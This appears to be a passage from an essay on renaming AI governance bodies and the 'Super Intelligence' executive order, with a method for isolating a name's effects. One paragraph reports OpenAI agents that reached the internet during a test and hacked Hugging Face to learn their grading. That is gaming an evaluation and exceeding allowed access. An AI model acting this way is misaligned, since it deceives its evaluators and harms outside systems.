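The Seoul summit suggests that the title did not determine the agenda. Its organisers took "safety" out of the title, but companies made more specific promises about safety there than they had at Bletchley Park. The French organisers of the Paris summit did widen the agenda, to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that summit a missed opportunity because he thought it neglected the risks. India's organisers presented "impact" as a move from discussion to measurable results. But each summit had a different host with different interests, so the titles cannot explain the agendas by themselves.

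In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, gave one of the few recorded reactions by a senior policymaker to the name itself. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. He treated "safety" as the name of a political position he opposed, and he criticized heavy regulation in the same speech. He might have reacted the same way to a conference called "AI Reliability" if its organisers had wanted the same rules.

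The British government gave a different reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. It thought the text did not do enough on global governance and national security. Three days later, Kyle renamed the institute.

Other names changed later or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, still had "safety" in its title when it came out before the Paris summit and again before the New Delhi summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept its name until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

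### What "AI security" covers

"Security", the word officials chose to replace "safety", is no clearer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists, describes how the term's meaning has shifted. A decade ago, people who worked on AI security mostly studied inputs that fool image classifiers and training data that attackers have corrupted. The agenda uses the term for the whole area where cybersecurity and AI meet, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), judging whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. The agenda notes that other people extend the term to AI's role in national security strategy.

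The British institute's meaning of "AI security" overlaps with that of Gekker and colleagues but isn't the same. A chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen is a central case for the institute, but the definition that Gekker and colleagues adopt doesn't mention biological weapons. Trump's order of June 2026, listed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", uses the word differently again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order tells agencies to protect federal infrastructure against risks from AI and to work with companies on AI security. Ministers, officials and researchers could therefore all support "AI security" and still disagree about what to fund.

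Gekker and colleagues want to fix this with a standard taxonomy, a shared set of definitions that would improve communication across the field. They scored each of their proposals for importance and for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. The taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so the specialists thought clearer language was worth the effort but less important than many other proposals. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, and some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, though the taxonomy seems unlikely to bring them much profit.

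The agenda also shows how easily research moves between "safety" and "security". It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. This work would use "provable security mechanisms" to stop specific dangerous or unaligned actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed similar controls under the name "provably safe". Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the agenda with Gekker, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studies how to contain models that might be working against their developers. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has also moved towards cybersecurity. Researchers may make such moves because they want money from officials who prefer "security" or because AI has become much better at hacking, and readers can't tell which from the labels alone.

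### Safety and cybersecurity specialists

The AI safety and cybersecurity communities still disagree, even though they share the word "security." Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (October 2026) described them as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

The AI safety and cybersecurity communities disagree about an incident in 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers have largely seen this and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment. Someone trained in cybersecurity might first ask why a test environment had a route to the internet. Both reactions are reasonable, and Kapoor and Narayanan present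 their own view as a middle ground between the two.

Some of the friction is about access to politicians. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief US senators on the dangers of AI. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. Another dispute is about policy. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that companies should make models with strong hacking skills widely available, with monitoring, because defenders outnumber attackers and can use the models to fix flaws first.

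Lee's and Saxe's complaints would remain if everyone used the same name for the field, but the name could still affect the outcome of a dispute like Lee's. When a government puts "security" in the names of its institute and budget line, cybersecurity specialists have a stronger claim to be consulted. This is the sort of effect that Rip and Voß's account of umbrella terms would predict, but nobody has yet counted whom governments invite.

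### "Super Intelligence"

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's complaints about the word "artificial" back to July 2025. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead. A week later he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Its stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's promise, potential and advancing capabilities. The only consultation it cites is a poll of his social media followers, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

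Federal agencies must use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The order also adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

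The American case separates a name from the law more cleanly than the others, because a company that had to obey a federal AI statute on 28 September had the same duties on 30 September, under a different name. When Kyle renamed the British institute, by contrast, he changed its remit in the same announcement. The American law may also change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) calculates the deadline as 28 November.

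For now, the name "Super Intelligence" implies far more than its legal definition requires. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out before the order that Trump was reusing an existing term of art. The legal definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so the name overstates much more than the phrase "guaranteed safe" does.

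Agencies complied quickly where they could do so by editing a web page. In August 2026, the menu on an announcement by NIST (2026) still listed "Artificial intelligence" among the agency's topics. By the day after the order, NIST's topic page, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, but it still directed readers to the "AI Risk Management Framework". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that senior NASA officials pushed to speed up changes to communications and computer systems, and that employees raised concerns.

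Two months later, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied but both terms still appeared on government websites. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names, including AXIS, whose first letter comes from "AI".

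### Reactions to the new term

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to continue saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached or are close to real superintelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), the writer David Litt objected that our shared language already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little.

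Lieu's distinction matters because other politicians want to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban the day after Trump's UN speech, and the Roll Call article *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes their target as one type of AI. Anyone who reads the proposal using the federal vocabulary could think it would cover spam filters. Legislators can prevent this confusion by including a definition in the law, but voters who hear about the proposal on the radio won't hear that definition.

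Technology companies were more willing to use the new name. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that some planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government, while others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. In Lawler's account, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that public hostility to AI and data centres will slow the industry, and the new label is part of an effort to change the subject. Lawler doubts that it will make AI seem less frightening.

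In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll didn't test whether either term changes what people believe. Most people already know a good deal about AI, so if a pollster gave each term to a random half of the sample, the difference in worry might be small, as it was for "climate crisis". But the two AI terms differ much more in what they suggest than "climate crisis" and "climate change" do, and "super intelligence" might well frighten people more.

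### Separating the name from everything else

Suppose an institute changes its name and its work then changes. The difference between before and after is a sum:

change in the work = effect of new priorities + effect of the new name + changes that would have happened anyway

A before-and-after comparison shows only the total change in an institute's research. To separate the effect of a new name from other causes, an investigator would also need other institutes for comparison. In an invented example, three institutes each devote 30% of their publications to bias. The first gets new priorities and a new name, and its share falls to 10%. The second gets the same new priorities but keeps its name, and its share falls to 14%. The third changes neither, and its share falls to 27% because the whole field is losing interest in bias.

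- The third institute shows that 3 points of the fall would have happened anyway.
- The second fell by 16 points, so the new priorities account for the other 13.
- The first fell by 20 points, which leaves 4 for the name.

Someone who looked only at the first institute might attribute all 20 points to the name. Comparing the three institutes works only if they would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful for real institutes. Canada and Japan still had AI Safety Institutes after Britain and the United States renamed theirs, so they are possible comparisons. But their governments and staff are different, and no country kept the name while making exactly the other changes that Kyle or Lutnick made.

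The order of events partly separates the effects of the new names from those of political change. In the United States, Trump's policy came in January 2025, the new partnership agreement by March and the institute's new name in June, so anything that had already changed by March cannot be an effect of the name. In Britain, the Labour government took office in July 2024 and kept the old name for seven months, so changes to the institute's work in that period would suggest the influence of the new ministers. Changes that came only after February 2025 could be due to either the new remit or the new name, because both were introduced on the same day.

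Draft work plans and budgets from late 2024 could show whether British officials had decided to drop work on bias before anyone proposed the word "security". The dates of job advertisements and staff transfers could also help establish the order of events. An investigator could also remove the names and dates from the institute's publications and ask specialists to sort them by subject, so that seeing "security" on a cover wouldn't influence the sorting.

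Such records are more useful for detecting the effect of priorities than the effect of a name. A name would more plausibly influence outsiders, such as researchers deciding whether to apply for a job or grant, and officials in other departments deciding whom to consult. The useful evidence would be lists of applicants and invitations from before and after the change, and a survey asking people who had considered applying what they thought the institute did.

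The "Super Intelligence" order allows a somewhat better test, because the legal definition did not change and Newsom's order kept the old term for California's agencies. A researcher could compare applications to a federal research programme and a similar Californian one, before and after September 2026. If only the federal applicants began to propose grander projects, the name would be a plausible cause.

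Federal applicants might also be responding to a president who was plainly enthusiastic about AI, whatever he called it. Trump announced an accord with AI companies on the same day as the order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By 4 October he had also announced a new federal group on the technology (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An agency could avoid this problem with a randomised experiment, sending two groups of researchers the same call for proposals with "AI" in one version and "Super Intelligence" in the other. Under the present order, it would need permission to use "AI".
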